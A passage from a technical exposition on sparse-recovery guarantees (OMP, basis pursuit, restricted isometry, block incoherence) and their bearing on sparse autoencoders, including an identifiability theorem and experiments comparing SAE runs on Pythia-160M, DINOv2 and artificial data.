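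(1 − δ₂ₖ)(1 + q²) ≤ (1 + δ₂ₖ)(q⁴ + q²).

This simplifies to δ₂ₖ ≥ (1 − q²)/(1 + q²) = 1/√2, so a smaller constant rules out any violation.

Mo's proof of the OMP bound uses a very similar pair of codes, with a single inactive direction in place of uᵢ. Basis pursuit compares the ℓ₁ norms of whole codes instead of correlations with individual dictionary elements, so its threshold does not shrink as k grows.

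The bound is sharp for large k. For any ε > 0 and any k of at least 5/ε, Cai and Zhang constructed a dictionary with δ₂ₖ below 1/√2 + ε for which basis pursuit fails on some code with k active features. At k = 40, the upper limit on δ₂ₖ in this construction is about 0.832, so the theorem leaves open whether a bound between 0.707 and 0.832 would guarantee recovery for that k.

### Four directions with two explanations

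Let us add a fourth feature, "skiing", to the example with December, snow and Christmas. Its direction is the mirror image of the one for Christmas:

D₄ = (0.57, 0.57, −0.6).

The sum of D₃ and D₄ is 1.13 times the sum of D₁ and D₂. The text about a snowy December, whose activation is D₁ + D₂, therefore has a second code with two active features:

x = D₁ + D₂ = 0.88D₃ + 0.88D₄.

The true code has an ℓ1 norm of 2 and the rival has a norm of 1.77, so basis pursuit returns the rival, which contains Christmas and skiing instead of December and snow. OMP makes the same mistake. The readings for D₃ and D₄ are both 1.13, compared with 1 for each active direction, so OMP selects one of them and then the other. The residual is then exactly zero, so the error can't be detected from the reconstruction.

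The uniqueness assumption fails here because the dictionary's spark is 4, and codes with two active features are guaranteed to be unique only if the spark exceeds 4. Without more information, no method could determine from the activation which pair of features the network used. In the example with three directions, by contrast, the code was unique and only OMP's selection rule failed.

If December has strength 2 and snow has strength 1, the two methods return different codes. The true code is the only one with two or fewer active features that gives this activation. The readings are 2, 1, 1.70 and 1.70, so OMP selects December, then snow, and recovers the code exactly. Basis pursuit returns (1, 0, 0.88, 0.88) because this code has a smaller ℓ1 norm (2.77 instead of 3), even though it has three active features.

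Basis pursuit fails for every pair of positive strengths on December and snow. For one particular code, *Necessary and Sufficient Null Space Condition for Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2018) states the exact requirement, which is that every null vector v satisfies

(the sum over i in S of sign(zᵢ)·vᵢ) + ‖v_R‖₁ > 0.

The condition depends on the support and signs of z but not on the sizes of its entries. Making one feature much stronger than another therefore doesn't affect whether basis pursuit succeeds, though it can allow OMP to succeed where it would otherwise fail.

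### Noise and shrinkage

When the activation contains an error of length at most ε, Cai and Zhang's condition still limits the error in the code. If the method minimises ‖z‖₁ among codes whose reconstruction is within ε of the activation, and the true code has at most k active features, the recovered code differs from it by at most

2√(2(1 + δ₂ₖ))·ε/(1 − √2·δ₂ₖ).

The factor multiplying ε is about 3.5 when δ₂ₖ is 0.1 and about 11.8 when it is 0.5, and it grows without limit as δ₂ₖ approaches 0.707. If the true code has weaker features beyond the strongest k, the bound gains a term proportional to their total strength divided by √k, so the guarantee weakens gradually as codes become less sparse.

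The theorem does not guarantee the correct support. In the three-direction example, where basis pursuit succeeds, the lasso with λ = 0.2 returns (0.88, 0.88, 0.04). The small Christmas entry appears even though the activation contains no error, and it stays nonzero for every positive λ that doesn't set the whole code to zero. Shrinking the December and snow entries leaves a residual along D₁ + D₂, and D₃ matches that residual better than D₁ or D₂ does.

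Shrinkage also depends on which features are active together. If the lasso finds the right support and all strengths are positive, it lowers them from their least-squares values by

(λ/2)(AᵀA)⁻¹1,

where A contains the active directions and 1 is a vector of ones. For a single feature this is λ/2. For two features of the triangle it is λ, twice as much, because their directions partly cancel. A feature can therefore have the same true strength in two texts but different reported strengths, depending on its company.

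Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers. Bal kept each SAE's selected features fixed and adjusted only their strengths to improve the reconstruction. For the SAE with an ℓ1 penalty, the adjustment closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by 22.5%. For a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features, the strengths changed by only 0.05%.

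Such a refit is an easy remedy when the support is right or contains only a few extra features. In the lasso example, least squares on the three selected directions restores (1, 1, 0). *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) includes a refit when learning dictionaries with ℓ1 codes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates feature selection from strength estimation in the encoder, so the penalty mainly influences which features are active and has less effect on their strengths.

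### Where the guarantees differ

Coherence guarantees apply equally to convex relaxation and greedy selection. Tropp also proved that the exact recovery condition ensures that both OMP and basis pursuit recover every code on a given support.

Under the exact recovery condition, the true code has a smaller ℓ1 norm than any rival code that uses inactive directions. Replacing each inactive direction in the rival with its least-squares approximation by the active ones produces the true code. The activation stays the same because it already lies in the span of the active directions, and the condition ensures that each replacement adds less to the ℓ1 norm than the direction it replaces.

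Therefore, if OMP recovers the codes on a support for all strengths, basis pursuit does too. The three-direction example shows that the converse is false. OMP can still do better for particular strengths, as the code (2, 1, 0, 0) in the four-direction example shows.

Restricted isometry does separate them:

| | OMP, k steps | Basis pursuit and the lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for every code | δₖ₊₁ < 1/√(k + 1) | δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 (basis pursuit) |
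| Largest pairwise overlap the condition permits at k = 40 | 0.156 | 0.707 |
| Width at which typical groups in a random dictionary meet it, k = 40 | about 7,200 | about 850 |
| Guarantee under noise | exact support if every strength is large enough | code error proportional to ε; support may be wrong |
| Bias in strengths | none from a penalty | shrinkage, unless refitted |
| Steps | k selections, each with a refit | many rounds over the whole code |
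| Very unequal strengths | often help | no effect on exact recovery |

The overlap limits exist because a restricted isometry constant is never smaller than the largest pairwise overlap. The certificates apply only when overlaps are within these limits, but the limits do not determine whether recovery succeeds. The largest overlap is 0.57 in both the three-direction and four-direction examples, well below 0.707, yet basis pursuit recovers every code in one and fails in the other. The isolated pair has a cosine of 0.9, which exceeds both limits, but its codes are still unique.

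The difference in width is also smaller in practice than it appears in the table, because the conditions must hold for every group of directions. For a random dictionary with d = 768 and n = 4,096, adding up the failure probabilities of all groups still guarantees recovery by basis pursuit for only two or three active features.

When both conditions hold comfortably, OMP has the better noise guarantee. Suppose k = 40 and both constants equal 0.1. OMP finds the exact support if every strength exceeds 5.6ε, and its refitted code is then within about 1.05ε of the true one. Basis pursuit's code is only guaranteed to be within 3.5ε, and keeping the entries above that size recovers the exact support if every true strength exceeds 6.9ε. Basis pursuit has the advantage where OMP has no guarantee, such as at a constant of 0.5.

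The computational costs differ too. A common lasso solver, iterative soft thresholding, repeats the update

z ← S(z + τDᵀ(x − Dz)),

where τ is a step size and S moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This is iterative hard thresholding with a fixed subtraction in place of the rule that keeps the k largest entries. Momentum speeds it up, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that no method guarantees a fixed proportional reduction in error per round for sparse coding in general.

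For the 768-by-4,096 dictionary, computing all the readings takes about 3 million multiplications. OMP does this 40 times for 40 features, plus the refits. A lasso solver that needs 200 rounds, with up to two passes through the dictionary in each, can take about ten times as many multiplications. OMP needs more computation as the number of active features, k, grows, so its advantage shrinks.

### Typical codes and phase transitions

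The guarantees so far cover even the worst choice of support and signs. Basis pursuit recovers most codes in a random dictionary at much larger k. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) describes a sharp threshold in k/d for Gaussian dictionaries. As the dictionary grows with d/n and k/d fixed, the fraction of supports and sign patterns that basis pursuit recovers approaches 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

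Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, explain where the threshold lies. Basis pursuit fails if the null vectors include a direction in which the ℓ1 norm does not increase. The directions of this kind form a cone, and the cone behaves much like a subspace with a certain dimension. Recovery becomes likely once the layer's width exceeds that dimension, which is approximately

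the minimum over τ ≥ 0 of k(1 + τ²) + (n − k)·E[(|g| − τ)₊²].

Here g is a standard normal random number, E denotes the average, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. For n = 4,096 and k = 40, the formula gives a width of about 250. At width 768, the threshold is about 180 active features.

By their theorem, an extra margin of 6.93√n dimensions, or about 440 for n = 4,096, is enough to guarantee success with probability 99%. This brings the total to about 690, which is below the width of 768. Basis pursuit therefore provably recovers any one code with 40 active features at least 99% of the time at this width, if the dictionary is Gaussian and drawn independently of the code. The corresponding estimate for OMP, 2k ln(n − k), allows about 46 active features at width 768.

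Donoho and Tanner tested whether the threshold depends on Gaussian entries. They solved 2,948,000 recovery problems using eight other kinds of matrix, including random rows of a Fourier-type transform and sparse matrices of zeros and ones. In small problems, the success rates differed detectably from those for Gaussian matrices, but the differences shrank as the problems grew. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) later proved that the threshold is the same for a whole class of random matrices.

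The experiment used no trained matrices. Donoho and Tanner observed that their examples all had a kind of weak independence, and that some matrices do not follow the pattern, such as one whose entries are all 1. A trained dictionary with clusters of similar directions may behave differently from a random one of the same shape.

Schnass (2018), in *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation*, compared OMP with basis pursuit on typical codes with random signs, where each strength was a fixed fraction α of the previous one. Apart from constants, OMP succeeds with high probability when kμ² ln n is below 1 − α, while the bound for basis pursuit is 1 regardless of α. Unequal strengths help OMP because they make the order of selection more predictable. With equal strengths, the random signs determine the order, and the proof would have to control interference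 for all 2ᵏ partial supports.

In Schnass's experiments, with 128 dimensions and dictionaries of 256 or 512 directions, OMP did better than basis pursuit when feature strengths decayed quickly and worse when they were nearly equal. The success rate of basis pursuit did not change with α, the ratio of each strength to the next larger one. Even moderate decay produces a wide range of strengths when many features are active. With α = 0.9 and k = 40 active features, the strongest is about 61 times as strong as the weakest.

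### What nonnegative strengths add

Basis pursuit can restrict strengths to nonnegative values, as most SAEs do. When the triangle's true code is (2, 1, 0), basis pursuit without this restriction returns (1, 0, −1), because the absolute strengths sum to 2 instead of 3. With the restriction, it returns the true code here and for every other nonnegative code with two active features.

Restricting codes to nonnegative values helps because it excludes many alternative codes. If the true code has support S, an alternative can differ from it only by a null vector whose entries outside S are all nonnegative. Recovery of every nonnegative code on S then requires only that each such null vector has a positive sum. Zhao (2013) used linear programming theory to derive an exact condition for recovering all nonnegative codes with k active features in *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest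 and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions*.

The gain is moderate for typical codes in a random dictionary. At d = 768 and n = 4,096, the threshold rises from about 180 active features to about 240. For k = 40, the width at the threshold falls from about 250 to about 210.

*Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (Ramamurthy, 2013) points out that a nonnegative code is sometimes unique even without a preference for sparsity. Least squares with nonnegative strengths then needs no penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) shows that this works well for dictionaries with a *self-regularising property*, meaning that nonnegative contributions cannot nearly cancel. A dictionary has this property if its directions all have clearly positive inner products with each other.

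The triangle does not, since its three directions cancel completely. Neither do random directions when n is much larger than d, because some positive combination of them almost certainly equals zero. Adding its coefficients to a nonnegative code gives another nonnegative code for the same activation, so the ℓ1 norm is still needed to choose between them. Nonnegativity also doesn't help in the four-direction example, because both explanations are positive.

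### When each advantage matters

Basis pursuit has an advantage over OMP when many features are active at similar strengths and their directions overlap moderately, because OMP most easily selects the wrong features under these conditions. For a random 768-by-4,096 dictionary, typical-case theory predicts this advantage between about 46 and 180 active features. At k = 40 active features, both methods should recover most codes, so the extra computation for basis pursuit is harder to justify.

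OMP is the better choice when a few features dominate, when shrinkage would matter and refitting is not possible, or when computing time is limited. Its weaker certificate is a poor guide to its performance on trained dictionaries. CoSaMP and iterative hard thresholding also have better certificates than OMP, but Mendoza-Smith found OMP more robust on SAE dictionaries than CoSaMP or a normalised version of iterative hard thresholding. This is probably because the noiseless guarantees assume exactly k-sparse activations, and the activations tested were not exactly k-sparse.

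Typical-case theory may be too optimistic about both convex and greedy methods for language. It assumes random supports, and Schnass's version also assumes random signs, so most interference cancels. An SAE's strengths are all nonnegative, and features active on the same texts may have directions with positive inner products, as the months did in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. Their contributions to an inactive neighbour then add up instead of cancelling. This hurts OMP most directly, but it can also give a competing code a smaller ℓ1 norm than the true code if a few inactive directions together reproduce what the active ones contribute.

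## Guarantees limited to the feature combinations that occur

A guarantee for every code with 40 active features covers combinations that are unlikely to occur in any text, such as 20 features for marine biology with 20 for abstract algebra. A method that only has to handle the combinations that occur can succeed with dictionaries that don't meet the conditions for that guarantee.

In the four-direction example, December with snow gives the same activation as Christmas with skiing. If every text is about December and activates exactly one of the other three features, any two codes together use at most three directions. Any three of the four directions are linearly independent, so no two codes give the same activation, even though the dictionary is the same.

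If we know which supports can occur, codes are unique whenever the directions in the union of any two of those supports are linearly independent. The proof is the same as for the spark condition.

This union can contain two features that are never active together, so their overlap still matters, though less than if they could be active together. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.9 and each text activates at most one of them. If feature 1 is active at strength 1, an error in the activation shorter than about 0.22 cannot make feature 2 the better match. If the method chooses the right feature, its estimate of the strength is wrong by at most the length of that error. If both features could be active at once, the combined error in their strengths could be about 3.2 times that length.

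### Blocks of similar directions

*Block incoherence* allows large overlaps only between directions in the same small group. *Sparse Approximation with Block Incoherent Dictionaries* (Peotta, Jost and colleagues, 2003) divides a dictionary into blocks and defines the block coherence μ_B as the largest overlap between two directions from different blocks. Its guarantee also depends on two properties of the blocks, R and ξ. R is the largest number of dimensions that any block spans. ξ is computed from a set of independent directions that spans each block, chosen to overlap as little as possible. It is the largest total overlap between one chosen direction and the others in its block.

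If an activation is a weighted sum of directions from m blocks, and

(2m − 1)·R·μ_B + ξ < 1,

then matching pursuit selects directions only from those m blocks. When every block contains one direction, R is 1 and ξ is 0, and the condition becomes the coherence condition (2k − 1)μ < 1. The proof follows Tropp's exact recovery argument, with all the directions of the correct blocks in place of the active directions. Peotta and colleagues also print a shorter bound, m < (1 − ξ)/(Rμ_B), but it allows about twice as many blocks as their proof supports.

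Suppose the 4,096 directions in a layer of width 768 form 2,048 pairs, and the two directions in each pair have a cosine of 0.5. The mutual coherence condition then guarantees recovery only when one feature is active (k = 1). Applying the Welch bound to one direction from each pair shows that μ_B is at least 0.029, so the block condition can hold for at most four blocks, or eight active features. If the cosine within each pair, ξ, is 0.9 instead, the condition can hold for only one block.

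Adding directions to a block can improve the guarantee. If a block also contains a direction perpendicular to one member of the close pair, that member and the new direction span the block, and ξ falls to zero even though the pair is as close as before. *Matching Pursuit with Block Incoherent Dictionaries* (Peotta and Vandergheynst, 2007) can therefore allow arbitrarily high coherence.

Matching pursuit is guaranteed to identify the right blocks, but not the right features within them. If "December" and "Christmas" share a block, it may select one when only the other is active. It may also need many steps. Peotta and Vandergheynst (2003), in *MP in Block Quasi-Incoherent Dictionaries*, proved that the squared length of the residual shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. For four blocks, each a pair of features with cosine similarity 0.5, this minimum is about 4%, so reducing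 the squared residual to 1% of its initial value could take 110 steps.

Other methods select whole blocks at once. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008) showed in *Block-Sparsity* that a block version of OMP recovers codes with k active blocks in at most k steps if a related measure of block coherence is small enough. The same condition guarantees that a convex method recovers them too. Selecting blocks suits features that occupy several dimensions, when the individual directions within the subspace have no separate meaning. But the researcher has to know the blocks in advance, and nobody has a list of them for a language model.

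### Overlap within the levels of a hierarchy

*Conditional orthogonality* applies a similar idea to hierarchies. *From Flat to Hierarchical* assigns each feature to a level and requires directions on different levels to be perpendicular, while directions on the same level may overlap by any amount. The definition is based on a finding by Park and colleagues that networks tend to represent parent and child concepts in perpendicular subspaces.

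Suppose "animal" is a parent feature with the children "dog" and "cat", which have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and are both perpendicular to the parent. A text about a dog activates "animal" at strength 1 and "dog" at strength 2. The readings are 1 for "animal", 2 for "dog" and 1.8 for "cat", so a TopK encoder with k = 2 wrongly selects "dog" and "cat". Matching pursuit first selects "dog" and subtracts its contribution. Only the contribution of "animal" remains, so the second step selects "animal" and the code is correct.

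If a dictionary's levels are perpendicular and each input activates at most one feature per level, matching pursuit recovers the code in one step per active level, however much the features within a level overlap. Each direction's reading depends only on the active feature of its own level. That feature has the largest reading on the level because every other direction there has a cosine below 1 with it. Subtracting its contribution doesn't affect the other levels.

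If a text activates both "dog" and "cat", the argument no longer applies. The block theorem treats each level as a block with μ_B = 0, so it guarantees only that matching pursuit selects from the right levels.

### Restricted isometry on observed supports

Using blocks or levels requires knowing how the features are organised. Nelson and colleagues instead use the supports that an SAE produces on real inputs. A dictionary satisfies the *approximate restricted isometry property* (aRIP) at level δ if, for almost every pair of independently drawn inputs, the restricted isometry inequalities hold with constant δ for every code that is nonzero only on the union of the two inputs' supports. The condition covers groups of up to 2k directions, but only those that can arise from two inputs.

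In a random dictionary of width 768, a typical group of 80 directions has an isometry constant of about 0.75, while the constant for the worst group is probably above 1. If the observed unions resemble typical groups, aRIP can hold with a constant below 1 even when ordinary restricted isometry does not.

But aRIP still applies to close pairs. If one input activates "December" and another activates "Christmas", the union of their active features contains both, even if no input activates the two together. So δ is at least as large as the overlap between any two features that the SAE uses.

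Nelson and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that SAEs that allow only nonnegative strengths often learn two nearly opposite directions for one feature, which puts δ close to 1. To avoid this, Nelson and colleagues use an AbsTopK encoder, which keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs.

### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs trained on the same data nearly agree if both meet six assumptions:

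- **aRIP:** both dictionaries satisfy it at some level δ below 1.
- **Richness:** for every feature, some two observed supports have that feature and no other in common. For every two features, some two observed supports with nothing in common contain one each.
- **Small error:** both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a distance ε, which must be below a limit given below.
- **Diversity:** on each observed support, the k strengths vary in k independent ways and fill a region of positive volume.
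- **Boundedness:** no activation is longer than some fixed B.
- **Least squares:** each SAE's strengths are the best possible ones for the support that it selected.

Let α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and C = 1 + 2/α, and let ζ measure the diversity of the codes. More precisely, ζ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a suitable set of k codes with the same support. After reordering and sign changes, each direction in one dictionary lies within

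E = 4√k·C·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ))

of its partner in the other. The two codes for any activation differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + √k·E·(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds go to zero as ε does, if everything else stays fixed.

The proof matches subspaces first, then features. Each observed support spans a k-dimensional subspace, and aRIP ensures that different supports span well-separated subspaces. Because the codes are diverse and the error is small, each subspace in the first SAE must lie close to one in the second. Richness then guarantees that there are two supports that share only one feature. Their subspaces intersect in a line along that feature's direction, and the matching subspaces in the second SAE must intersect in nearly the same line.

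After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This revealed that their original diversity assumption was too weak. It required a varied set of codes for each support in the first SAE, but the proof also needed the inputs with those codes to share a support in the second. The list above contains the corrected assumption. Lean checked the bounds, but the proof that the new assumption yields suitable sets of codes is still a conventional one. The formal proof also showed that the bounds need neither the second half of the richness assumption nor least squares.

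### Where the assumptions fail

The first half of the richness assumption fails whenever a child feature is active only when its parent is. Every text that activates "dog" also activates "animal", so any two supports that contain "dog" have at least two features in common. If a feature is active on every input, as December is in the example at the start of this section, the assumption fails for every other feature.

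This failure can leave more than one dictionary consistent with the data. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions P and Q, and texts activate either P alone or both. A second dictionary could replace Q with Q′ = (P + Q)/√2, halfway between the two. Any activation pP + qQ then equals (p − q)P + √2·q·Q′, which also has at most two active features. Both dictionaries reproduce all the data exactly, so we cannot tell from the activations alone which is right. In the December example, the codes are unique if the dictionary is known, but if it is unknown, the direction for snow is ambiguous in the same way.

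Diversity may also fail. Nelson and colleagues regard such a failure as pathological, since the SAE would be using k features to describe something that varies in fewer than k ways. But a TopK SAE always selects k features, even for inputs simple enough to need fewer.

The limit on the error is the hardest assumption to meet. It is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)/(8√k·C).

For activations of length 1 and k = 40, this is at most about 0.0066, even with the most favourable dictionary and codes. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had errors of about 0.4, roughly 60 times as large. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these SAEs, though it identifies properties that should help two runs agree.

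Where it applies, the theorem guarantees only that training runs agree. But the proof does not require the second dictionary to come from training. If the network's true features met the same assumptions, with the same n and k, they could replace the second SAE, and the learned dictionary would have to be nearly correct. Nobody can check whether a real network's true features meet these assumptions, so Nelson and colleagues do not claim that an SAE satisfying aRIP has found the true features, or that the agreement between runs would extend to other kinds of data.

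### Agreement between trained SAEs

Since δ is hard to compute, Nelson and colleagues measure how far the eigenvalues of a group's Gram matrix are from 1 on average:

R(S) = the mean of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ.

This equals each feature's total squared overlap with the others in the group, averaged over the group. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 79/768, or 0.103. To find groups likely to cause trouble, they take the 80 features with the largest scores on a single input instead of combining the supports of two inputs.

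Because R(S) is an average, it can miss the worst case. In a group of 80, a pair with cosine 0.9 adds only 0.02 to R(S). R(S) would have to be below about 0.013 to guarantee that δ is below 1.

They trained several SAEs of each type from different random starting points, always with width 768, 4,096 directions and k = 40. Besides TopK and AbsTopK, they tested an *identifiable SAE* (iSAE), which adds a penalty on R(S) to AbsTopK, and an iSAE with an encoder that refines its code over five steps. The activations came from the language model Pythia-160M, the vision model DINOv2, and artificial dictionaries.

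They paired the directions of two runs and computed the average cosine between partners. They measured support agreement as the number of features that both runs selected, divided by the number that at least one run selected. They also ran OMP on each learned dictionary to see how well the runs would agree when a different method found the codes.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | R(S) | Dictionary cosine | Support agreement, encoder | Support agreement, OMP |
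|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | iSAE, five steps | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
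| | iSAE, five steps | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |
| Artificial, random directions | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | iSAE, five steps | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced R(S) from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions. Agreement between the OMP codes rose from 0.398 to 0.472, or from about 23 shared features out of 40 to 26. But agreement between the SAEs' own encoders fell from 0.631 to 0.526, or from about 31 shared features to 28, and the dictionaries matched slightly less well. Better conditioning therefore helped OMP, which computes each code from scratch, but not the encoder that the SAE uses. On DINOv2, the penalty raised both kinds of support agreement.

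The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia-160M but also the lowest agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from the training process. In a test of how well the SAEs captured concepts chosen in advance, accuracy on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.906 to 0.909, so higher agreement brought no visible benefit.

Under the ideal conditions of the artificial data, with random directions and no noise, two runs of the five-step iSAE selected almost identical features. They did so even though their error was about five times the theorem's limit, so the theorem's assumptions are stricter than they need to be. TopK did badly partly because the feature strengths were negative about half the time. A TopK SAE would need two opposite directions for each of the 4,096 features to represent both signs, but it had room for only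 one.

In another artificial dictionary, the true directions formed clusters. The penalty reduced R(S) from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised the encoders' support agreement from 0.393 to 0.497. The five-step version reached an agreement of 0.873, but its R(S) was 0.230, probably because the true directions overlap this much and a dictionary that matches them must too. A penalty on overlap can therefore push an SAE away from the true features. The published figures compare runs only with each other, not with the true directions, so they can't show whether this happened.

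### A sparse autoencoder built on matching pursuit

The *matching pursuit SAE* (MP-SAE) in *From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder and does not penalise overlap. It subtracts the offset b from the activation, then runs matching pursuit for a set number of steps, using the dictionary directions as probes. Each step selects the direction with the largest inner product with the residual, not the largest absolute value. Training backpropagates through all the steps together to adjust the dictionary.

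The main test used a tree of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Three of the 11 top-level concepts had three children each. A child could be active only with its parent, and no two children were active together, so each input had one or two active concepts. The test set the overlap between concepts with the same parent to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 and kept concepts at different levels perpendicular. Because there were no more concepts than dimensions, it tested hierarchy but not superposition.

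Even with no overlap, a ReLU SAE and a variant of TopK learned child directions that leaned towards the parents, a failure known as absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, whose first few directions must also reconstruct the activation on their own, avoided this in some runs but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly at overlaps of 0 and 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly. At 0.9 all the methods did poorly. MP-SAE kept the levels separate but selected only one child for each parent.

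The failure at 0.9 must come from learning the directions, not from the encoder's selection rule. Directions in different levels were perpendicular and each input activated at most one concept per level, so matching pursuit would have found every code exactly if given the true dictionary.

The method succeeded at low overlap even though the tree violates the richness assumption and the data fit more than one dictionary. Matching pursuit reproduces an activation with a parent and a child in two steps only if their directions are perpendicular, and it generally needs more steps with the alternative direction Q′. The encoder is therefore biased towards perpendicular levels, which happened to be correct in this test. If a network's true child directions leaned towards their parents, this bias could produce the wrong dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that the method may be a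 poor fit for features without this kind of structure.

On trained vision models, MP-SAE learned dictionaries with higher cumulative coherence than those of other SAEs, but the directions it selected for any one input had lower cumulative coherence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern on images of handwritten digits, where the first directions selected tended to look like whole digits and later ones added pen strokes. They cite block incoherence as a reason to expect matching pursuit to cope with overlapping directions. However, the block theorem requires the overlaps to stay inside small blocks, and high coherence across the dictionary doesn't show that they do.

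The low coherence among selected directions is partly a result of the method. After matching pursuit subtracts one direction, the residual is perpendicular to it, so a second direction with cosine similarity 0.9 to the first can match the residual only through its perpendicular component, which is 44% of its length. MP-SAE would therefore tend to avoid selecting similar directions together even if the network used both. Low coherence within each input also does not imply aRIP, which depends on the combined features of two inputs. Since δ is at least as large as the largest overlap among the features in use, a highly coherent dictionary may satisfy aRIP only with δ close to 1, where the theorem guarantees very little.

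Most of the evidence from trained networks concerns vision. With the same number of active features, MP-SAE reconstructed activations from SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT better than other SAEs did. The only language test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* used a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With 100 active features, MP-SAE again had higher coherence across the dictionary and lower coherence among the directions it selected. The model is far smaller than Pythia-160M, and the test did not measure whether separate runs produced the same features.

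## Encoders that choose features in one pass

A standard SAE encoder multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and applies a threshold once. The proofs for OMP track the residual at each step, and those for basis pursuit concern the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm. An SAE encoder computes no residual and does not solve an optimisation problem for each input, so these theorems don't cover it, even if its dictionary meets their conditions.

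### When the largest readings belong to the active features

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a guarantee for the simplest TopK encoder, which reads each feature along its own direction and keeps the k largest readings. Suppose the activation contains no error and the k active features have positive strengths between z_min and z_max. The encoder selects exactly those features if

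kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max).

The proof compares two bounds. The other k − 1 active features can lower an active feature's reading by at most (k − 1)μ·z_max, so every active reading is at least z_min − (k − 1)μ·z_max. An absent feature's reading is at most kμ·z_max. The active features therefore have the largest readings whenever

(2k − 1)μ < z_min/z_max,

which is slightly less strict than the published condition.

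If all strengths are equal, this is the same coherence condition that guarantees recovery by OMP and basis pursuit. Unequal strengths make the one-pass condition harder to meet, because even the weakest active feature must exceed the interference from the strongest. OMP only requires some active feature to have the largest reading at each step.

For example, suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions and are active at strengths 10 and 1. Feature 3 is inactive and has inner product 0.2 with feature 1 and 0 with feature 2. The readings are 10, 1 and 2, so TopK with k = 2 selects features 1 and 3. OMP selects feature 1 and subtracts it, which leaves readings of 0, 1 and 0, so it selects feature 2 next. The coherence is 0.2, which is low enough to guarantee that OMP recovers every code with two active features.

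For a 768-by-4,096 dictionary that reaches the Welch bound, the one-pass guarantee covers up to 15 active features of equal strength. It covers up to eight if the strongest is twice as strong as the weakest, and up to two if it is ten times as strong. In a typical random dictionary of this shape, a strength ratio of 2 limits the guarantee to one active feature.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that a trained autoencoder's dictionary has sufficiently low coherence, although Makhzani and Frey argued that it does. Their coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, and good reconstruction only means that some sparse code fits. No dictionary with the shapes and sparsity that Mendoza-Smith used could meet the condition. In *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that autoencoders recover the signals behind their inputs more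 accurately as those signals become sparser.

### The width that linear readout needs

An encoder doesn't have to read a feature along its own direction. Garg and colleagues allow each feature i any readout vector bᵢ, and require the inner product ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ to be within ε of the true strength for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log n is enough, and that a width of order

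(k²/log k)·log(n/k)

is necessary. Nonlinear methods such as basis pursuit need only order k log(n/k).

The upper bound uses random directions as their own readout vectors. If every pair of directions has an overlap below ε/k, then k active features can change a reading by less than ε in total. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width is a large enough multiple of k² log n/ε².

The lower bound uses the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, Dⱼ⟩. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries measure interference. Its rank is at most d because all the vectors lie in d dimensions. By a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair with interference above ε/k.

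Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for one readout vector to receive this much interference from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. An input that activates those k features at strength 1 gives the absent feature a reading larger than ε in absolute value, which contradicts the requirement. The argument uses only positive strengths, so it still holds if strengths must be nonnegative.

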